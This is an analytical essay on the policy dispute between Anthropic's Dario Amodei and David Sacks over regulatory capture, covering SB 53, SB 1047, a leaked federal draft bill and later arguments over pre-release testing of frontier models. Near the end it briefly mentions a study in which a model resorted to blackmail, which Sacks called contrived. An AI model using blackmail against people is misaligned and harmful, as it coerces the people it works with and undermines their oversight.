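The claim that SB 53 burdens Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic is weak. OpenAI and Google have the same duties under the law. Complying might cost Anthropic slightly less because it already had a published safety policy, but Anthropic says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft did too. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that could be fined. Several big trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill, which would be surprising if it favored established companies.

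Sacks would have a better case against what Anthropic proposed later. Its June 2026 framework, which Quartz (2026) describes, would require testing, outside evaluators and strong security, with fines tied to global revenue. It would cover developers that train models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if they have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A new company that raised billions and spent them on research before selling anything would escape SB 53's main duties but would be subject to the framework's. WIRED similarly noted that a handful of promising startups could arguably reach the revenue threshold soon. A company with a billion dollars for research can probably afford an evaluator, but it is at least the kind of entrant Sacks had in mind.

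Anthropic's motive is the hardest part to test. The exemption is good evidence about the burden on startups but weaker evidence about motive, because Anthropic could have supported it simply to get a bill passed. The reply that startups are its customers is also weak evidence, since those customers aren't potential rivals. *Reason* argued that people should be sceptical whenever the head of an established company asks for regulation. That's a sensible starting point, but scepticism alone doesn't distinguish a cynical company from a sincere one whose preferred rules happen to help it.

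Amodei said in December that in 2024 he had read public choice economics, the study of how interest groups influence government, to see whether the capture argument made sense. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries but that critics were applying the idea to AI in a way that made almost no sense. He is not a neutral judge. His claim that Anthropic's lobbying is partly why some parts of the government have been hostile to it is more useful evidence, because it describes harm to the company. Of the capture charge's three premises, one is solid, one is weak for SB 53 and somewhat stronger for later proposals, and nobody has shown the third to be true.

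### How longstanding was the position?

Amodei called the preference for a uniform federal approach Anthropic's "longstanding position". SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that went much further than SB 53, is an early test of that claim. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, and created a state board to oversee developers.

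In his December account, Amodei said he spent many hours a day on SB 1047 for several weeks. He wrote several alternative versions of the bill and most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, because he thought Newsom would veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. Anthropic tried to soften the industry's opposition and failed. It still published a cautiously supportive letter, and Amodei phoned the governor to repeat its position. This shows that Anthropic was willing to back a fairly demanding state law without waiting for Congress, which is compatible with preferring federal rules.

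Amodei's description of Anthropic's preference for a federal standard as "longstanding" sounds a little too strong next to Clark's thread from a week earlier in October 2025. Clark wrote that Anthropic had "updated" its views on regulation, including on the importance of a federal standard, because of its work with startups. Anthropic may still have held the basic view for a while, but Clark presented it as something the company had partly learned.

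Anthropic's position on what the rules should contain changed more. In 2025 it asked mainly for transparency. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that this had been right at the time, but that the risks were "clearly here" and it was time for binding regulation. He could defend the change, since the 2025 proposal had said that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether more rules were needed. Anthropic also asked Congress in June not to block state laws without a rigorous federal law to replace them, which was similar to Amodei's argument about the moratorium.

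### The leaked draft and Amodei's explanation

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, independent evaluators would assess frontier developers and could be paid by them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. California used that scale to decide which risks companies must disclose, and it is much more restrictive as a test for when the government may intervene.

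The draft would also have preempted SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws, but it sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. Anthropic's draft was also written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. But Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of AI automating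 AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state law on AI safety only in return for "a very strong federal standard". He promised to revise the preemption language so that states could, for example, set standards for evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported this promise. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. He seems to be right at least about preemption, because the draft would have stopped states from filling the gaps it left.

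Amodei went further in his December post, a reply to an AI safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He said that congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's framework in legislative language, that the text was too broad on preemption, and that making it look like a complete bill had been a mistake. He also said he had not read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports the same admission. According to the translated post, he took final responsibility for the errors but said the text was not even a first draft of what Anthropic wanted overall.

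This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said when the draft leaked. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthropic may have wanted Congress to pass these provisions and expected others to add more, but preemption would have taken effect whether or not they did.

Amodei said that Anthropic spent much of 2025 and 2026 resisting repeated attempts at federal preemption, partly in private and partly by funding opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation. This supports his claim to have been broadly consistent, since the leaked draft was a small part of that work. It also makes the October 2025 statement look rather modest, because in it Amodei described the disagreement as being about "a single proposed amendment" and defended SB 53 as "a single state law". He now says that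 Anthropic always saw SB 53 as a beginning, and that the law helped the company push stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for state regulation in 2025, but he was right that it wouldn't stop at California.

Amodei's statements about a national standard are also in tension. In June 2025 he said that a federal standard could supersede state laws, and in October he preferred a "uniform" approach to a patchwork. In December 2026 he said that federal rules should be mainly a floor, not a ceiling. A floor lets every state add its own requirements, so it doesn't remove the patchwork. Anthropic has fairly consistently opposed preemption that puts nothing in place of state law, though the leaked draft was a partial lapse. It has not been consistent about how uniform the rules should be.

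Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Amodei expects the next few months to be intense for legislation, and he isn't sure that Anthropic will draft another bill. He said the company would instead judge state and federal bills by whether they include internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and the power to hold back unsafe models. If Anthropic kept to the position Amodei took in December, it would have to ask for changes to the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws.

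## How the statement was received

Most coverage on 21 October and soon after treated Amodei's statement as an attempt to repair relations with the White House. Reporters wrote more about whom he wanted to please than about whether his claims were true.

### Vance, Trump or the investors

Nolan wrote in Fortune that Amodei had used Vance's words against Sacks, and also that Amodei "tried to place himself on the side of Vance". The second description fits the text better. Amodei cited Vance in the first and last paragraphs and called his position "wise", but nothing he quoted from Vance contradicts Sacks, who had never argued against curing diseases.

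404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* was much more critical, saying that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump". It quoted his praise for the AI Action Plan, his account of meeting the president and his list of White House events that Anthropic executives had attended.

"Grovels" is too strong for what Amodei wrote about Trump himself. He reported a good conversation with Trump but did not compliment him personally. He also stated his disagreement over the moratorium and promised to "stand up for the policies we believe are right". Still, sending an executive to an event about AI in schools is almost no evidence of a company's policy, and the only reason to mention it is to show goodwill. Amodei's omissions support 404 Media's reading better than the passages it quoted, because he left out nearly everything he had said against Trump and the administration.

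404 Media also thought that Amodei "clearly" meant to calm investors, who were watching a government official attack one of the biggest AI companies. It offered no evidence about investors, but one passage does suggest this motive, because Amodei called Anthropic the fastest-growing software company in history and gave its revenue figures, which have no bearing on anything Sacks had said. But he also twice boasted of turning money down, once by refusing to build certain products and once by refusing Chinese customers, which would be an odd way to reassure people who cared only about returns.

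Axios gave a simpler commercial motive: an AI company that falls out with the administration can lose government contracts and influence over policy. It concluded that Anthropic's positions hadn't changed but that the public quarrel was pushing the company into "damage control". This seems the best reading, because Amodei announced no new policy and put the points of agreement first.

### What the news reports got wrong

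Other outlets mostly summarised the statement. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* said Amodei went "out of his way" to assure Trump that they agreed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) emphasised the conflict more, as did CNBC's report, which Newsio republished as *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks’ claims*. Several accounts differ from the statement in ways that change its meaning.

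| Outlet | Its version | Amodei's text |
|---|---|---|
| Nextgov | SB 53 has a "profit threshold" | The threshold is annual gross revenue of $500 million |
| Nextgov | Claude's outputs have "no detectable bias" | No model is "fully politically balanced in every reply" |
| Nextgov | "Many other AI companies" opposed the moratorium | "Many other organizations" did |
| Bloomberg Law | Anthropic praised a set of executive orders | It praised the AI Action Plan |
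| Newsio | Keeping America's lead in AI is part of Anthropic's mission | It is a separate reason for the company's policy work |
| 404 Media | Anthropic didn't support SB 53 until the bill exempted smaller companies | Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version |

The first error matters most for the argument about startups, because a profit threshold would exempt any company that loses money, however large, so SB 53 could miss some of the developers it was written for. The second error makes Amodei sound much more confident about bias than he was.

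404 Media may have the order of events right, but Amodei didn't say that the company's support had depended on the exemption.

The Decoder wrote that Amodei's hard line on China closely followed Trump's policy. This is misleading on chips, because Anthropic had openly criticised the administration's policy on them. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53. If true, this is evidence against the idea that the big AI companies wanted the law as protection from startups, and Amodei could have used it, but he criticised no competitor by name.

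### Sacks and Musk as messengers

404 Media accepted part of the case against Anthropic. It said many of the industry's critics would agree that frightening talk about AI is self-serving, because it makes AI companies seem more valuable and powerful. Some would add that the companies use that impression to shape regulation in their favour.

Only the second of these is regulatory capture. The first would benefit Anthropic whether or not any law passed, and it's hard to test because even a sincere warning that a product is powerful advertises it. This criticism applies better to Clark's essay than to Amodei's statement, which contains hardly any warnings.

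404 Media thought the argument would be "far more compelling" from someone other than Sacks and Musk. In its view, the two had found a better way to influence AI regulation to benefit their own companies and investments, by working for the president and publicly bullying competitors. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) had raised a similar question five days before the statement, noting that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy tech circles. It also asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

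Musk has the more obvious conflict of interest, since xAI competes directly with Anthropic. Both men's interests are a good reason to distrust their claims about Anthropic's motives, but they matter much less to what SB 53 costs a small company, which anyone can investigate by reading the law.

### The argument resumes in 2026

The White House did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment on the day of the statement, and Sacks continued to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down as AI czar because his time as a special government employee had run out. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of experts from industry and universities. In July he was still warning of "companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks'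 case against AI regulation* (2026), which said he had kept his influence after giving up the title.

By July 2026, Anthropic was asking for more than disclosure. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" on 27 July. Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test frontier models before release.

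The new quarrel began on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the accusation of regulatory capture (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

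The remark is hearsay from unnamed people, and Anthropic's head of communications called it "complete and utter nonsense". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, also denied it, and that Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight". Baker then said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley found the story believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging. Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the alleged remark.

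Amodei replied on X on Saturday 15 August. He rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely, and said that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it. Fair institutions can spread power out, he argued, as courts do when they protect people who would fare badly under mob justice. Amodei then said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He gave three kinds of example:

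- SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost.
- Anthropic had recommended stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones.
- Anthropic wanted a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" to lead to limits on the pace of the very best models, while companies that were catching up carried on freely.

### Customers in October, competitors in August

Amodei gave Sacks a better answer in August than he had in October 2025. In October he defended Anthropic by pointing to the startups among its customers, which left out its potential rivals. In August he addressed the competitors directly and said his proposals would hurt the business interests of frontier companies, including his own.

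Amodei wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below the threshold. That goes further than his October wording and overlooks the lighter duties the law places on smaller companies training frontier models.

The stricter tests for frontier models would help a challenger only until it caught up. Suppose testing delays a frontier model by two months and a weaker one by two weeks. A company in third place gains on the leader with each release. Once its model is good enough to take first place, it must also wait two months, probably with less money to get through the delay. Limits on the pace of the best models have a similar flaw, since they let a challenger draw level but could stop it from pulling ahead. The rules Amodei favours could therefore protect Anthropic's lead just when a rival threatened it, though this doesn't show that Anthropic wants them to.

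Sacks wrote in reply that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval while China adopted no such constraints. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

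Amodei does think AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributes this to the cost of computing. Models improve as developers spend more on them, so the companies with the most chips pull ahead whether or not anyone regulates them. He argued that open-weight (freely downloadable) models help only somewhat, because people still need chips to run them. If he's right, leaving the industry alone wouldn't produce the wide distribution Sacks wants, though a slow approval system could still make the concentration worse.

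Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison doesn't help much with frontier AI, where there are already few competitors and each spends enormous sums before selling anything. Kahn also pointed out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules weaken the claim that China won't regulate, but they aren't the pre-release tests that worried Sacks.

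The administration's position had also changed. Amodei said he was "very supportive" of its reported plan to test frontier models before release, and open-weight models as they approached the frontier. Benzinga noted a report from earlier that month that the White House would exempt open-weight models, so he may have been praising a stricter plan than the White House intended. Even so, the administration seemed partly to support federal pre-approval by the summer of 2026. Sacks, who had attacked Anthropic in October 2025 as the administration's AI adviser, was by then criticising the push for it.

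### Fear and trust

Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres. Amodei had not defended such warnings in October, but this time he did. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he denied having been too negative and blamed a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. He said an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

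That is a reasonable defence of honesty about risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings were accurate. Sacks criticised the warnings on the next *All-In*, on 21 August. According to Shortform's summary of the episode, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), he accused Anthropic of orchestrating fear. His examples included its prediction that half of entry-level knowledge jobs could disappear within one to five years, and a study in which a model resorted to blackmail, which he said the company had contrived to get an alarming result. The five years haven't passed, so it's too early to call the jobs prediction false.

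Sacks also attacked the idea, which Amodei had endorsed, of a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator that supervises American stockbrokers. He said that FINRA protects big banks from startups and that an AI version would amount to a government agency with power over releases.

The same summary includes a complaint that Amodei had avoided the capture criticism for 18 months and then answered Baker quickly. The complaint is unfair, because the October statement discussed startups at some length, although Amodei did not make his argument about competitors until ten months later.

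In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had renewed calls for regulation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

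Liability has a clear advantage over an approval system because a new company doesn't have to wait for permission to release a model. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. If only one company follows the advice to slow down voluntarily, it falls behind the others.
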